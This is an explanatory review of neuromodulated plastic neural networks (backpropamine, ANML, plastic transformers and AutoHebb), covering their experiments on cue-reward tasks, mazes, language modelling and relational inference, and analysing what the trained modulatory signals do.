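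The trace also affects how gradient descent can train the neuron that produces M. Suppose the presynaptic neuron is active again later, with an activity of 1, and the coefficient is 0.4. In the retroactive form, each unit of M at step 3 adds 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 to the later input of the receiving neuron, so gradient descent can adjust M according to whether a larger value would have helped. In the simple form, M at step 3 has no effect on this connection, so no gradient reaches M at that step through it.

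Learning isn't guaranteed to follow success just because the signal M can be positive or negative. Over many steps, the average Hebbian change equals the average of M times the average joint activity, plus the covariance of the two. Only the covariance depends on whether the activity coincided with whatever M responds to. If M is 1 after half of the trips through a maze and 0 after the others, its average is 0.5, and habits unrelated to reward grow at half the speed of plain Hebbian learning. If M is 0.5 and −0.5 instead, this growth cancels out. Miconi and colleagues list this kind of interference among the problems still to solve. Their training method may find an M that avoids it, but the equations don't guarantee that it will.

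### Cues and rewards

Miconi and colleagues based their first task on experiments with animals. At the start of each episode, they generated four cues, each a random string of 20 ones and zeros, and made one of them the target. The network saw two of the cues in succession and then a signal to respond. It had to answer 1 if the target was in the pair and 0 otherwise. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. An episode lasted 200 time steps and contained about 15 trials, with random delays that kept the network from relying on timing.

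The network has to work out the target from its rewards. Suppose it sees cues A and B, answers 1 and earns a reward of 1. The target must be A or B. If the next pair is A and C, the outcome of that trial will show which one it is. Two trials can therefore be enough if the network remembers what the cues looked like. An agent that guesses at random earns nothing on average, and one that is always right earns about 15 per episode.

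The networks had 200 recurrent neurons, and only the connections among those neurons were plastic. Miconi and colleagues trained four kinds of network, with 10 runs of each: simple modulation, retroactive modulation, plain plasticity and no plasticity. Both kinds of modulated network learned the task. The networks with plain plasticity failed, as did those with no plasticity, which could learn only through circulating activity.

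Simple modulation succeeds in this task even though the reward always comes after the cues have gone. This is probably because a recurrent network can keep some activity about the cues going until the reward arrives, which leaves joint activity for M to multiply. The worked example had no such activity because it followed a single connection whose neurons had fallen silent.

A network can learn from reward without the modulatory signal M. In an earlier version of the experiment, every episode used the same four cues, each with a single 1 among three zeros, and networks with plain plasticity learned only somewhat more slowly than modulated ones. The reward is one of the network's inputs, so it changes the activity of the neurons, which in turn changes what the Hebbian rule records.

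When the four cues are permanent, training can store them in the fixed weights, so the network only has to learn which one is the target in each episode. With random cues, it has to memorize four new strings while also finding out which one is rewarded. Miconi and colleagues hypothesize that modulation helps most in cases like this, where a network has to learn complicated new patterns together with their reward values. Two versions of one task can't establish this. The cues differ in length as well as novelty between the versions, so either could be responsible.

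### The 9×9 maze

The second task, from the 2018 study, is a maze on a nine-by-nine grid with 16 evenly spaced wall blocks inside it. A reward is hidden on one of the open squares, a different one in each episode. When the agent steps on that square, it collects the reward, is moved to a random location, and has to find its way back. At each step it receives only the layout of the three-by-three patch around it, its last action and its last reward. Because the walls form a regular pattern, many places look the same.

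In 2018, networks with plain plasticity had already collected much more reward in this maze than networks without it, over 15 runs of each. Networks whose connections all shared one plasticity coefficient also got stuck at a low reward, so plasticity alone was not enough, and training had to set it separately for each connection.

For the newer study, Miconi and colleagues halved the number of recurrent neurons to 100 and shortened the episode from 250 steps to 200. Over nine runs, networks with either form of modulation earned more reward than networks with plain plasticity. At points along the training curve, the researchers tested the difference between simple modulation and plain plasticity, and marked where it was significant at the usual 5% threshold. Unlike in the task with random cues, the difference was one of degree, because the networks with plain plasticity also learned to find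 the reward, but less well.

In both reward tasks, training set the learning rate of the plain plastic networks, and the rate then stayed constant. The experiments therefore compare a varying M with the best constant that gradient descent could find, much as Soltoggio and colleagues compared their evolved signal with an m held at 1. None of the experiments included a network whose plastic learning rate followed a preset schedule.

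### Predicting the next word

The third experiment had no rewards. A network predicted each next word in newspaper text from the Penn Treebank, a long-standing benchmark in language research. The training set contains 929,000 words and the test set 82,000, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words.

The score is perplexity, which measures how much probability a network gave to the words that actually came next:

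perplexity = e^(−average of ln p), where p is the probability given to each correct word

If a network gives the first word a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, the average of the logarithms is the logarithm of 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. The network's average uncertainty is the same as if four words were equally likely. A lower perplexity means better predictions. A network that gave every word in the 10,000-word vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of 10,000.

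Miconi and colleagues started from an LSTM with two layers of about 200 cells each. An LSTM layer has four sets of recurrent connections. One carries the data, and the other three operate the gates that control what the layer stores and passes on. They made only the data connections plastic, about 40,000 per layer. All versions had the same number of trainable parameters, about 4.8 million, so the plastic ones had slightly smaller layers to make room for their coefficients. The researchers searched equally thoroughly for the best training settings for each version, then ran each one 16 times. The table shows the average perplexity on the test text with its 95% confidence interval.

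| Network | Perplexity | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LSTM | 104.26 ± 0.22 | |
| With plain plasticity | 103.80 ± 0.25 | −0.46 |
| With simple modulation | 102.65 ± 0.30 | −1.15 |
| With retroactive modulation | 102.48 ± 0.28 | −0.17 |

The most informative comparison in the table is between plain plasticity and simple modulation. In the plain version, training tuned a separate learning rate for each plastic connection, while in the modulated version each connection had its own multiplier for the layer's M. The two versions therefore had almost the same freedom to make some connections learn faster than others, but the modulated version also let all the rates in a layer rise and fall together as the network processed its input. This makes the comparison a fairly clean test of whether the variation in M is useful, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to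 chance (p = 0.000001).

The advantage of retroactive over simple modulation is much less certain. If the two forms were equally good, a gap at least this large would occur about 6.6% of the time (p = 0.066), above the usual 5% threshold. So the eligibility trace, the more biological of the two designs, has no demonstrated benefit over simple modulation here. Perhaps it helps little with next-word prediction because each prediction can be checked at the next step.

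All of the gains are small. Perplexity falls by 1.7% from the first row of the table to the last, which means that the typical probability of the correct word rises from about 0.96% to 0.98%. The training procedure may have limited the gains, because it calculated the effects of each weight over stretches of only 20 words. It therefore could not reward the network for storing something that became useful 50 words later, which is where plastic connections might be expected to help.

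### The larger language model

The ordinary LSTM in the table was a good example of its type. *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization* (2014), by Wojciech Zaremba and colleagues, reported a perplexity of 114.5 for a similar network and 78.4 for a larger one with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it doesn't simply memorize the text. An improvement of one or two points is small compared with that difference, and might disappear in a better model.

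Miconi and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on a model with 24.2 million parameters and three LSTM layers. Stephen Merity and colleagues had introduced this model in *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017), and it had set a record on the Penn Treebank. Over five runs, the median perplexity was 62.48 without plasticity and 61.44 with simple modulation. The worst modulated run, at 61.68, was better than the best run without plasticity, at 62.40. The modulated model also had slightly fewer parameters, because Miconi and colleagues had removed one cell from each of the two larger layers.

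The improvement is again about 1.7%, so it also appears in a stronger model. This result is harder to interpret than the one from the small networks because there was no version with plain plasticity. We can't say how much of the gain came from modulation and how much from having plastic connections at all.

The model also performed worse than the original, for which Merity and colleagues had reported a perplexity of 57.3, well below either of the new figures. Miconi and colleagues left out dropout on the recurrent connections and, for lack of computing power, trained on much smaller batches of text. When Merity and colleagues removed that form of dropout from their own model, its perplexity rose by 11.6 points, more than ten times the improvement from modulation. Modulation also changes the recurrent connections, and these runs don't show whether the two techniques would add to each other's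 benefits or interfere with each other.

Newer language models have since surpassed all of these networks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reported a perplexity of 20.50 on the Penn Treebank without any training on the task. The comparison is uneven, because GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of other text and the LSTMs had only the benchmark's 929,000 words. The older scores are still useful for comparing networks that were identical apart from their plasticity.

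### One neuron per layer

Each layer of the language networks had its own modulatory neuron, which took its input from that layer's activity on the previous word. In preliminary experiments, Miconi and colleagues also tried a single modulatory neuron for the whole network and one for every node. Both arrangements did worse, and the researchers did not pursue them.

This is the only direct comparison of scope in the study, and the widest signal did worse. It is hard to say how strong this evidence is, because Miconi and colleagues published no figures for it. A single neuron for two layers sends both the same value, even if one layer should be storing something while the other should keep its connections unchanged. Separate neurons avoid this conflict but need many more weights. In a layer of 1,149 cells, giving each cell its own modulatory neuron would take about 1.3 million weights, compared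 with about 2,300 for the compromise Miconi and colleagues chose for the large model.

In that compromise, one neuron per layer produces a common value, and each cell multiplies it by its own number. If the common value is 0.4 and three cells have multipliers of 2, 0.5 and −1, their connections learn at rates of 0.8, 0.2 and −0.4. The third cell's records move in the opposite direction from the others'. When the common value doubles, all three rates double. The signal is the same throughout the layer at any moment, but training determines how its effects differ between cells.

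The networks in the cue task and the maze had a single plastic layer, so one value of M reached every plastic connection directly, without multipliers, and this worked. A network-wide signal may therefore be a handicap only when different parts of the network need to learn at different times. Miconi and colleagues wanted to try several signals in one network, each with its own inputs and targets, as seems to be the case in the brain. Some later designs still use one signal. In *AutoHebb* (2026), a separate control network produces a single number that governs all changes to the plastic weights, and *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers* (2025) uses one global factor in a transformer, the type of network behind current language models.

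## Later tests on inference, memory and continual learning

After *Backpropamine*, researchers tried modulated networks on two harder kinds of problems. In one, a network must learn many things in a row without forgetting the earlier ones. In the other, it must work out relations it has not seen during the episode.

### ANML and the gating of activity

Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues (2020), including Miconi and Clune, returned to catastrophic forgetting in *Learning to Continually Learn*. They built a system called ANML (A Neuromodulated Meta-Learning algorithm) from two networks. A prediction network classifies images. A neuromodulatory network receives the same image and outputs a gate between 0 and 1 for each neuron in one layer of the prediction network. The gate multiplies that neuron's activity.

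In the inner loop, the prediction network learns by ordinary gradient descent instead of a Hebbian rule. The gate still controls learning, because gradient descent changes a weight in proportion to the activity that arrives through it. For a weight in the last layer, which receives the gated activity:

change in weight = learning rate × error signal × gate × activity

If a neuron has an activity of 0.8 and a gate of 0.5, only 0.4 gets through. This halves both the neuron's influence on the answer and the changes to its outgoing weights. A gate of 0 silences the neuron and freezes those weights.

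Beaulieu and colleagues gated activity because they thought controlling learning alone would not be enough. In their example, a network stores chess and cycling in separate parts, so practising one doesn't damage the other. But it will still do both badly if both parts send commands to the muscles at the same time.

The tests of ANML used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters. The outer loop used 963 of them. The trained system then learned 600 new characters one after another, seeing each character's 15 examples once. By the end it had made almost 9,000 updates since it last saw the first character, and it classified 63.8% of new examples correctly. The previous best method, OML, has no gating network and got 18.2%, or 44.2% when only its last layer kept learning, as in ANML. When the examples came in random order, which largely removes the problem of forgetting, ANML reached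 71%, so learning the characters in sequence lowered its accuracy by only about a tenth.

Less forgetting can't fully explain ANML's lead over OML, because ANML did better even when it learned the characters in sequence and OML learned them in random order. The gate also seems to make the characters easier to tell apart. A simple classifier that compared patterns of activity in the gated layer identified 57% of examples before gating and 81.1% after.

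ANML also relies on repeatedly resetting some of the last layer's weights to random values during training. *Reset It and Forget It* (2023) reports that leaving out such resets lowered ANML's accuracy on new material from 67.0% to 41.5% in one test and from 78.2% to 70.4% in another. OML's training includes resets too, so they don't explain the gap between the two methods.

ANML's gating network receives only the image as input, so unlike the modulatory neurons in the maze experiments, it gets no information about whether the last answer was right.

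### Plastic transformers

An ordinary transformer can pick up a new task from examples in its input without changing any weights, because it can refer back to earlier parts of the input. In *Enabling Robust In-Context Memory and Rapid Task Adaptation in Transformers*, published in October 2025, Siddharth Chaudhary examined whether plastic weights would add to this ability. The plastic weights are in the feed-forward layers, which process each position in the input separately. They start at zero with every new sequence and change at every step:

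new plastic weight = (1 − η) × old plastic weight + η × coefficient × pre × post

This resembles the fading rule from 2018, but η is now a modulatory signal that the network computes at each step for all its plastic layers:

η = 0.2 × s × min(1, 1 / size of the joint activity)

Here s is an output of the network, squeezed between 0 and 1, and the last factor shrinks the signal when the combined activity of the plastic layers is large. Because η is never negative, it can't reverse learning as M can in backpropamine, but it controls forgetting. Suppose a plastic weight is 0.5 and its coefficient is 1. With η at 0.2 and both neurons at 1, the weight becomes 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the neurons are silent, it falls to 0.4. With η at 0, it stays at 0.5 whether or not the neurons are active.

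Chaudhary also tested a gradient-based rule. It replaces the product of the two activities with the gradient of an error that the network computes from its own outputs, without access to the right answer. The same kind of signal scales these changes. The table shows averages over three runs.

| Task | Measure | Hebbian | Gradient-based | No plasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall five symbols after a 20-step delay | Accuracy | 72.7% | 74.5% | 72.1% |
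| Recall the reward that went with each cue | Error | 0.065 | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Classify photographs from one example per class | Accuracy | 31.9% | 27.4% | 28.9% |
| Classify Omniglot characters from one example per class | Accuracy | 23.7% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Estimate a function from 10 examples | Squared error | 1.546 | 1.589 | 1.997 |

Hebbian plasticity did best at classification, and the network with the gradient-based rule recalled the most symbols after a delay. Both kinds of plasticity reduced the error in estimating a function, by amounts too similar to rank them. Neither helped the network remember which cues went with which rewards. Chaudhary suggests there may have been too few pairs for the network to need plastic weights.

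I would not put much weight on these differences, if only because both classification tasks had five classes, so guessing gives 20%.

The plastic network from 2018 was almost always right on a similar test with characters. The transformers had only two layers and trained very briefly, on 100 sequences for the symbol task. The rules may also rank differently in other networks. In an earlier study of recurrent networks by Duan and colleagues, which Chaudhary uses for comparison, the gradient-based rule estimated a function with lower error, 0.301 against 0.378.

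The experiments also don't show that modulation matters. When Chaudhary replaced the 0.2 in the equation for η with 0, η stayed at 0 throughout, so the Hebbian network's plastic weights never left zero and it had no plasticity. Its accuracy on photographs fell to 29.6%, close to that of the network without plasticity. Chaudhary concludes that Hebbian learning depends critically on the adaptive signal, but testing this would require a network with a constant η above zero.

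### How AutoHebb works

*AutoHebb*, by Daniel Levine, David van Dijk and Kenneth Kay, appeared in October 2026 and tests modulation more directly. The network has two parts. The main network receives a pair of items and gives one of two answers. The control network receives the activity of the main network's last hidden layer, together with a feedback input of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong. From these it computes the modulatory signal m, which lies between −1 and 1. The plastic weights then change by a three-factor rule:

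new plastic weight = λ × old plastic weight + η × m × pre × post

λ controls fading and was 1 in the main tests, so nothing faded. Connections combine fixed and plastic weights, as in backpropamine. The outer loop trains η, the coefficients, and the fixed weights of both parts.

The signal is self-generated, so two correct answers can produce different values of m if the main network's activity was different.

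The main network is feedforward, unlike the recurrent networks of *Backpropamine*, so anything it carries from one trial to the next must be in its plastic weights. The network needs no eligibility trace, because the update immediately follows the answer and uses the activity that produced it.

Levine and colleagues also built a version with two control networks. Each computes its own m, which governs its own set of plastic weights on the same connections:

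strength = fixed weight + coefficient 1 × plastic weight 1 + coefficient 2 × plastic weight 2

### Ranking and grouping

The ranking task is called transitive inference, and psychologists have long used it with people and animals. Eight items, A to H, have a hidden order, and the network must choose the higher-ranked item in each pair. In 20 training trials it sees only neighbours, such as A with B or B with C. Its plastic weights then freeze, and it is tested on pairs such as B and E. It has never seen this pair, but B ranks above C, C above D and D above E, so it should choose B.

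The score excludes pairs with A or H, because A is always the right choice in training and H is always the wrong one. B and E are harder to rank, since each ranks above one neighbour and below the other.

In the grouping task, the network judges whether two items belong together. The items form three groups of three, such as ABC, JKL and XYZ. If the network learns that A belongs with B and B with C, it should infer that A belongs with C. It must also infer that A and L do not belong together. Neither pair appears in training. The score is the average of the accuracy on same-group pairs and the accuracy on different-group pairs, so a network that always answers "different" gets 0.5.

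Levine and colleagues call these inferences "zero-shot" because the tested pairs don't appear in the episode's training trials. But the outer loop trained the networks on such pairs, using other random items, and gave them triple weight. The networks therefore learned how to make this kind of inference over many episodes, and the test measures whether they can apply it to new items.

For comparison, the researchers trained Hebbian networks without m. After each answer, these networks process the pair again with the feedback as an extra input, and the Hebbian rule records the resulting activity. One version uses the plain Hebbian product, and the other uses the broader, four-term rule from the maze experiments of Soltoggio and colleagues. The table gives average accuracy over six training runs, plus or minus two standard errors.

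| Network | Ranking | Grouping |
|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two signals | 0.986 ± 0.006 | 0.933 ± 0.014 |
| AutoHebb, one signal | 0.904 ± 0.053 | 0.945 ± 0.042 |
| Unmodulated, four-term rule | 0.878 ± 0.022 | 0.844 ± 0.015 |
| Unmodulated, plain Hebbian rule | 0.765 ± 0.040 | 0.717 ± 0.050 |
| ANML | 0.702 ± 0.011 | 0.831 ± 0.005 |

On grouping, both AutoHebb networks clearly beat the best unmodulated one. Much of the difference comes from same-group pairs, which the one-signal network got right 92.6% of the time and the four-term network 74.1%. On ranking, the one-signal network did only slightly better than the four-term network, and their error margins overlap. It did much better than the plain Hebbian network on both tasks. The plain Hebbian network is the closer match for comparison because AutoHebb multiplies the same Hebbian product by m.

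Adding a second signal raised the ranking score from 0.904 to 0.986 but had no effect on grouping. The second signal came with a second set of plastic weights, so either the added memory or the added control over it could explain the higher score. Separating these explanations would require testing a network with two sets of plastic weights and a single signal, which Levine and colleagues don't report.

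Other tests measured whether the networks could connect things they had learned separately. Networks trained only on single rankings learned the order of A to D, then E to H, and finally saw a few trials with D and E. They then had to compare items across the two lists. The network with two signals scored 0.976, the one with a single signal 0.918 and the four-term network 0.838. In a grouping version, a new item joined an existing group by being paired with one member. The network with one signal scored 0.862 and the one with two scored 0.837, compared with 0.736 for ANML and 0.571 for the four-term network. The gap between the one-signal and four-term networks is the largest advantage over unmodulated Hebbian learning in these single-task tests.

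One-signal networks trained on eight items could also rank 14. They stayed above chance on every kind of inferred pair with 14 items, but fell to chance on some kinds with 20. With more than five groups, ANML overtook AutoHebb in overall accuracy. AutoHebb still recognized items that belonged together but increasingly put unrelated items in the same group. In other analyses, Levine and colleagues recorded how m fell when they repeated one pair many times, and extracted the algorithms that some simplified networks used.

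The settings may have favoured AutoHebb in some comparisons. The researchers tuned the other methods on ranking and kept those settings for every task, whereas AutoHebb had a lower outer-loop learning rate for grouping than for ranking. This matters less for the comparison with unmodulated Hebbian networks, which used the same rate as AutoHebb on grouping.

### Two tasks in one episode

The most demanding test combined ranking and grouping. A network learned one task and then the other, with no cue for which task it was doing, before having to make inferences in both. The outer loop had trained the networks on such episodes.

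| Network | Ranking, learned first | Grouping, learned second | Grouping, learned first | Ranking, learned second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoHebb, two signals | 0.877 | 0.772 | 0.777 | 0.888 |
| AutoHebb, one signal (three runs) | 0.700 | 0.567 | 0.548 | 0.637 |
| Unmodulated, four-term rule | 0.716 | 0.519 | 0.537 | 0.663 |
| ANML | 0.630 | 0.700 | 0.693 | 0.617 |

Only the network with two signals did reasonably well on both tasks in both orders. A-GEM, an established method for reducing forgetting, stored every trial from the first task and scored 0.874 on ranking when ranking came first, but its other three scores were close to chance.

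Even the two-signal network often failed to recognize that two items belonged to the same group. It was right on only 61% to 64% of same-group pairs, compared with about 92% of different-group pairs. The imbalance was bigger for ANML, which had overall scores of about 0.7 but was right on fewer than half of the same-group pairs.

The network with one signal mostly failed and did no better than the four-term network. However, its figures come from three training runs instead of six, and its score varied widely between runs (0.700 ± 0.207), so some runs may have learned to rank while others didn't. These results don't establish that one signal can't handle two tasks. As in the ranking test, the advantage of the second signal may also come from the extra plastic weights, which could let the network store the two tasks separately.

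### Larger models and natural tasks

These experiments used small networks and artificial material. AutoHebb's items are random strings of 100 values, each 1 or −1, and the hidden layers in its main tests have 200 neurons. Beaulieu and colleagues acknowledged that learning one handwritten character is a simple task. They suggested trying ANML on reinforcement learning and combining it with modulated Hebbian plasticity.

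Training is one obstacle to larger tests. The outer loop's calculation passes through every plastic change, so longer episodes need more memory. For the two-task experiment, Levine and colleagues had to use smaller batches to avoid running out of memory, even though the network had few parameters. They also limited the network to two hidden layers, because deeper versions needed extra techniques to keep training stable. In Chaudhary's transformers, the gradient-based rule became unstable with eight layers. The Hebbian rule remained stable, but its recall hardly improved.

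Other recent work adds applications but does not settle the question of scale. *Where to Bind Matters* (2026) adds a Hebbian memory to image-processing transformers, but the task is again to recognize characters from a few examples. Its gate controls how much of the stored memory reaches the output, not how much the network stores. *Hebbian Attractor Networks for Robot Locomotion* (2026) applies Hebbian learning to robotics, and *NeuroPlastic* (2026) adds modulation to the optimizer that trains a network.

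Levine and colleagues propose adding AutoHebb's components to existing transformers, but they have not tested this. Chaudhary leaves open how plastic transformers compare with large pretrained models that learn from examples in their prompts. A fair test would give both kinds of model the same new examples, remove those examples from the input, and check what each model could still use. Plastic weights could help there because they can retain information after it leaves the input.

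## What trained networks use the signal for

Training determines what a modulatory signal responds to, so researchers have to record the signal in a trained network to find out. In *Backpropamine*, Miconi and colleagues plotted the modulatory neuron's output over several trials of the cue task and described its reaction to reward as complex and time-dependent. The neuron could also respond to the network's other inputs, which included the current cue, the network's previous answer and the time since the episode began.

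### Why the sign is hard to read

The equations of backpropamine count against reading a rise in the signal after a reward as something like pleasure, or a fall after a failure as something like displeasure. Reversing the sign of the weights that produce M in a trained network turns an M of 0.8 into −0.8, and every plastic record then moves in the opposite direction. Reversing the sign of every plasticity coefficient as well cancels the effect on the plastic weights. For example, a connection with a coefficient of 0.4 and a record of 0.2 has a plastic weight of 0.08. After both reversals, its coefficient is −0.4 and its record is −0.2, so its plastic weight is still 0.08. The same is true of every other connection at every moment, so the altered network gives the same answers and earns the same reward as the original.

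For any network in which reward makes M positive, there is therefore an equally successful one in which reward makes M negative. If the sign stood for pleasure or displeasure, the two networks would have opposite feelings about the same event while behaving identically. A defender of the emotional reading could instead look at the signal's effect, such as whether it makes the last action more likely next time. That is a better test, but it requires knowing the coefficients and which neurons were active when the signal arrived. The signal's size and timing are safer to interpret than its sign because they are the same in both networks.

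### How a network learns a ranking

In *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2025), Miconi and Kay worked out in detail what the signal does in one kind of network. The network has 200 recurrent neurons and learns by the retroactive form of backpropamine. Its task is very similar to the ranking task in *AutoHebb*, which Kay later co-wrote. The network gets 20 trials on pairs of neighbouring items, then 10 on any pair. Each item is a random string of 15 binary values.

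Each trial lasts four time steps. The pair appears at step 1, the network answers at step 2, it receives a reward of 1 or −1 at step 3, and step 4 is a delay. Miconi and Kay reset the neurons' activity and the traces at the start of every trial, so that only the plastic weights could carry information from one trial to the next. Without this reset, the networks processed information from two successive trials at once, which made them harder to analyse.

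Miconi and Kay trained 30 networks for 30,000 episodes each. Two ended up performing clearly worse than the rest. The other 28 seemed to have learned much the same method, and Miconi and Kay examined one of them closely.

By the end of the first 20 trials, this network represents each item as a position on a single scale. The researchers found this scale by freezing the plastic weights, showing the items one at a time and measuring how closely the activity at step 2 matched the output weights, which turn activity into a choice. The match fell steadily from strongly positive for A to strongly negative for H.

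The network then needs no further learning to compare two items. The input weights for the second item are nearly the negative of those for the first, with a correlation of about −0.9, so the network in effect subtracts one item from the other. Suppose B sits at 0.4 on the scale and E at −0.1. The difference is 0.5, and the network will probably choose B even if it was never trained on that pair. If D sits at 0.1, the difference between D and E is only 0.2, and the network makes more mistakes. It was least accurate on neighbouring pairs, even though they were the only ones in its first 20 trials. Monkeys show the same pattern. Training produces this arrangement of the input weights, but networks whose input weights stayed at their random starting values did about as well.

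### What the signal does within a trial

The network uses the modulatory signal m to move the items to their places on the scale. Gradient descent tuned η, the rate at which the eligibility traces fade, and consistently brought it to about 1, so a trace holds only the latest joint activity and almost nothing from before. As a result, m at step 3 acts on the link between the activity of steps 1 and 2, and m at step 4 acts on the link between steps 2 and 3. During the first two steps m has no effect, because the traces are still empty.

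The recordings show two quite different patterns.

| Step | m after a correct answer | m after a wrong answer | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, when the reward arrives | Negative | Negative | Links between items shown together |
| 4, the delay | Positive or near zero | Strongly negative | Places of items on the scale |

Anyone who took negative values for displeasure would have to conclude that the network dislikes being right, but only for one time step.

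The negative value of m at step 3 makes the network link the two items in a pair with the same sign. At step 2, while answering, the network also brings back recoded forms of the two items it has just seen. An earlier version of the study, Miconi and Kay's *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2023), reports that this happens even on the first trial, before any plastic weight has changed, so gradient descent must have built it into the fixed weights. Because of the subtraction, a pair such as D and E leaves D in the activity with a plus sign and E with a minus sign. Plain Hebbian learning would link D to the negative of E. A negative m reverses the link, so that D will later bring back E with the same sign as D, and whatever moves one item will move the other the same way. If m followed the reward at this step, the sign of the link would depend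 on whether the network had answered correctly.

According to Miconi and Kay, the step-3 signal is consistently negative early in the episode and then rises gradually. This part of the signal looks more like a schedule than a reaction to events, because it comes at the same point in every trial, whatever the reward. The network has no input for the trial number, so the slow rise presumably comes from the accumulated changes in its plastic weights. Still, an engineer might be able to replace it with a fixed schedule without losing much.

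The signal at step 4 depends on whether the answer was right, so it could not be fixed in advance. The recoded items are active at step 2. At step 3, the network brings back a recoded version of its output weights, with a sign that depends on which item it chose. At step 4, m changes the link between the recoded items and the recoded weights. After a mistake, m is strongly negative and moves the items away from the positions on the scale that led to the wrong choice. After a correct answer, m either strengthens the existing arrangement or barely changes it.

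The network deals with the delay in an unusual way, by reviving the items in its activity. By step 4, the items have been gone from the input for three steps. The standard remedy would be a longer eligibility trace, but the traces here are about as short as they can be.

A search for the revived items' original activity patterns found nothing after step 1, because the recoded version of an item had a correlation of less than 0.1 in magnitude with the original. Miconi and Kay reasoned that a useful pattern would have to account for each connection's own fixed weight and plasticity coefficient. They calculated such patterns and found them at step 2. The method is indirect, since it looks for patterns derived from the hypothesis itself. However, the 2023 version also reports that the more strongly an item reappeared at step 2, the further it moved along the scale at step 4. They also wrote a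 simple program that followed the same procedure without any neurons, and it learned suitable places for the items.

### Linking two lists

By reviving items, the network can change the rank of an item that isn't in the current trial. Miconi and Kay tested this with the two lists that *AutoHebb* later used, A to D and E to H, followed by four trials of D and E to link them. The network could then rank pairs drawn from both lists, such as C and F, though training had not included this task. In a control condition, where the network saw E and F once instead of the four linking trials, it did far worse than chance on pairs such as C and E, because E was at the top of its list and C was near the bottom of its list.

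The first encounter with D and E shows how the link forms. D has only lost and E has only won, so the network always picks E and is always wrong. Besides D and E, the activity at step 2 contains C, which earlier trials linked to D, and F, which earlier trials linked to E. B and G also reappear, but more weakly. C has the same sign as D, and F the same sign as E. When the strongly negative m arrives at step 4, C and D move up the scale together and E and F move down, so one mistake starts to lift the first list above the second.

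Miconi and Kay checked this using episodes in which, by chance, the network had never seen C with D before it saw D and E. In those episodes C didn't move, and neither did F if the network had never seen it with E. An item moved only if an earlier trial had linked it to one of the items being shown.

After linking, however, the network did poorly on the pairs next to the join, especially C and D. Monkeys have trouble with the same pairs. A likely reason for the network's errors is that the correction moves D further than C, which narrows the gap between them or even reverses their order.

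The two weaker networks used the signal as a standard three-factor rule would. Their m followed the reward closely at step 3, so it strengthened or reversed the link between the items at step 1 and the answer at step 2. Miconi and Kay call this solution passive and the other one active. The passive networks could rank a single list passably well but could not link two lists, because their activity represented only D and E during a linking trial, and no value of m could have moved C or F in the ranking.

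The passive and active networks had the same architecture, training procedure and reward, and both computed m themselves. Yet m tracked reward as it arrived in the passive networks and barely responded to it in the active ones. The signal can therefore carry different information even when its origin is the same. The active networks' extra ability also came less from the signal than from what their activity contained when the signal arrived.

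An emotional state in an animal often outlasts the event that caused it. In these networks, the modulatory signal m takes a new value at every time step, and a run of mistakes can affect its later values only through the plastic weights. This is partly because the researchers reset the network's activity between trials. Without the resets, a network might carry a modulatory state from one trial to the next.

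### The smallest network that can rank

In *AutoHebb*, Levine and colleagues trained networks with fewer and fewer parts to find the simplest one that could still do each task. The simplest network that could rank had no hidden layer, only one set of connections from the items to the answer. In these networks, the signal m depended mainly on whether the answer was right, so the researchers replaced it with 0 after a correct answer and a fixed negative number after a wrong one, and the network could still rank.

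What remains is short enough to write out. Every item has one number for when it appears on the left and another for when it appears on the right, and these start at small random values. In each trial, the network does the following:

1. It subtracts the right-hand item's number from the left-hand item's, and chooses the left-hand item if the result is positive.
2. If the answer is correct, it changes nothing.
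3. If the answer is wrong, it multiplies the difference by a learning rate, subtracts the result from the left-hand number and adds it to the right-hand number.

Suppose B is on the left with 0.02 and C is on the right with 0.08. The difference is −0.06, so the network wrongly chooses C. With a learning rate of 0.7, which Levine and colleagues found works for eight items, each number changes by 0.042. B rises to 0.062 and C falls to 0.038. The difference is now 0.024, so the network would choose B.

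Each correction multiplies the difference by 1 − 2 × the learning rate. At a rate of 0.7 the factor is −0.4, so a single correction always puts the pair in the right order. At a rate below 0.5, repeated corrections of one pair would shrink the difference toward zero but never reverse it.

The algorithm is still a three-factor rule. The joint activity contains the answer the network just gave, and a negative m pushes the connections away from that answer. The network needs no positive signal, so it learns without anything resembling a response to success. Levine and colleagues also prove that, with one particular learning rate and slightly randomized starting weights, the network makes only a finite number of mistakes if some set of weights can rank the items correctly. After the last mistake, the signal stays at zero.

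This network can't link lists, because each mistake affects only the two items shown. The simplest version that could link them had a hidden layer and two sets of plastic weights. The first set records which items have appeared together, and the second records how earlier trials turned out. When D appears, the first set brings back C, and the network also uses C's record. Under idealized conditions, including a perfect ranking within each list and suitable learning rates, a single trial with the linking pair is enough to put all the items in order.

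Levine and colleagues could not produce linking with only one set of plastic weights, although they don't claim to have proved it impossible. Both algorithms used the same signal, which was 0 for a correct response and negative for a wrong one. As in Miconi and Kay's active networks, linking depended on recalling absent items and did not require a richer signal.

The idealized signal is enough for ranking, but it may leave out some of what the trained networks do, because their signal, m, can also vary with the main network's activity.

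### The same pair a hundred times

In one test, Levine and colleagues showed trained networks the pair D and E another 100 times after the usual 20 training trials. This kind of repetition disrupts some learning methods, because if every trial pushes D up and E down, they can end up on the wrong side of their other neighbours. ANML and the related method OML became much less accurate on other pairs containing D or E, in some cases falling to chance or below. AutoHebb's accuracy hardly changed. Its modulatory signal shrank quickly during the repeats and was fully suppressed after about 20.

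The network that Miconi and Kay analysed kept its rankings after many repeats of one pair, as living subjects do, although its training had included nothing like this. Levine and colleagues call the effect self-regulation, which is accurate but does not identify what the signal was responding to. It could have been the lack of errors, the repetition itself, or something closer to what we would call boredom in an animal.

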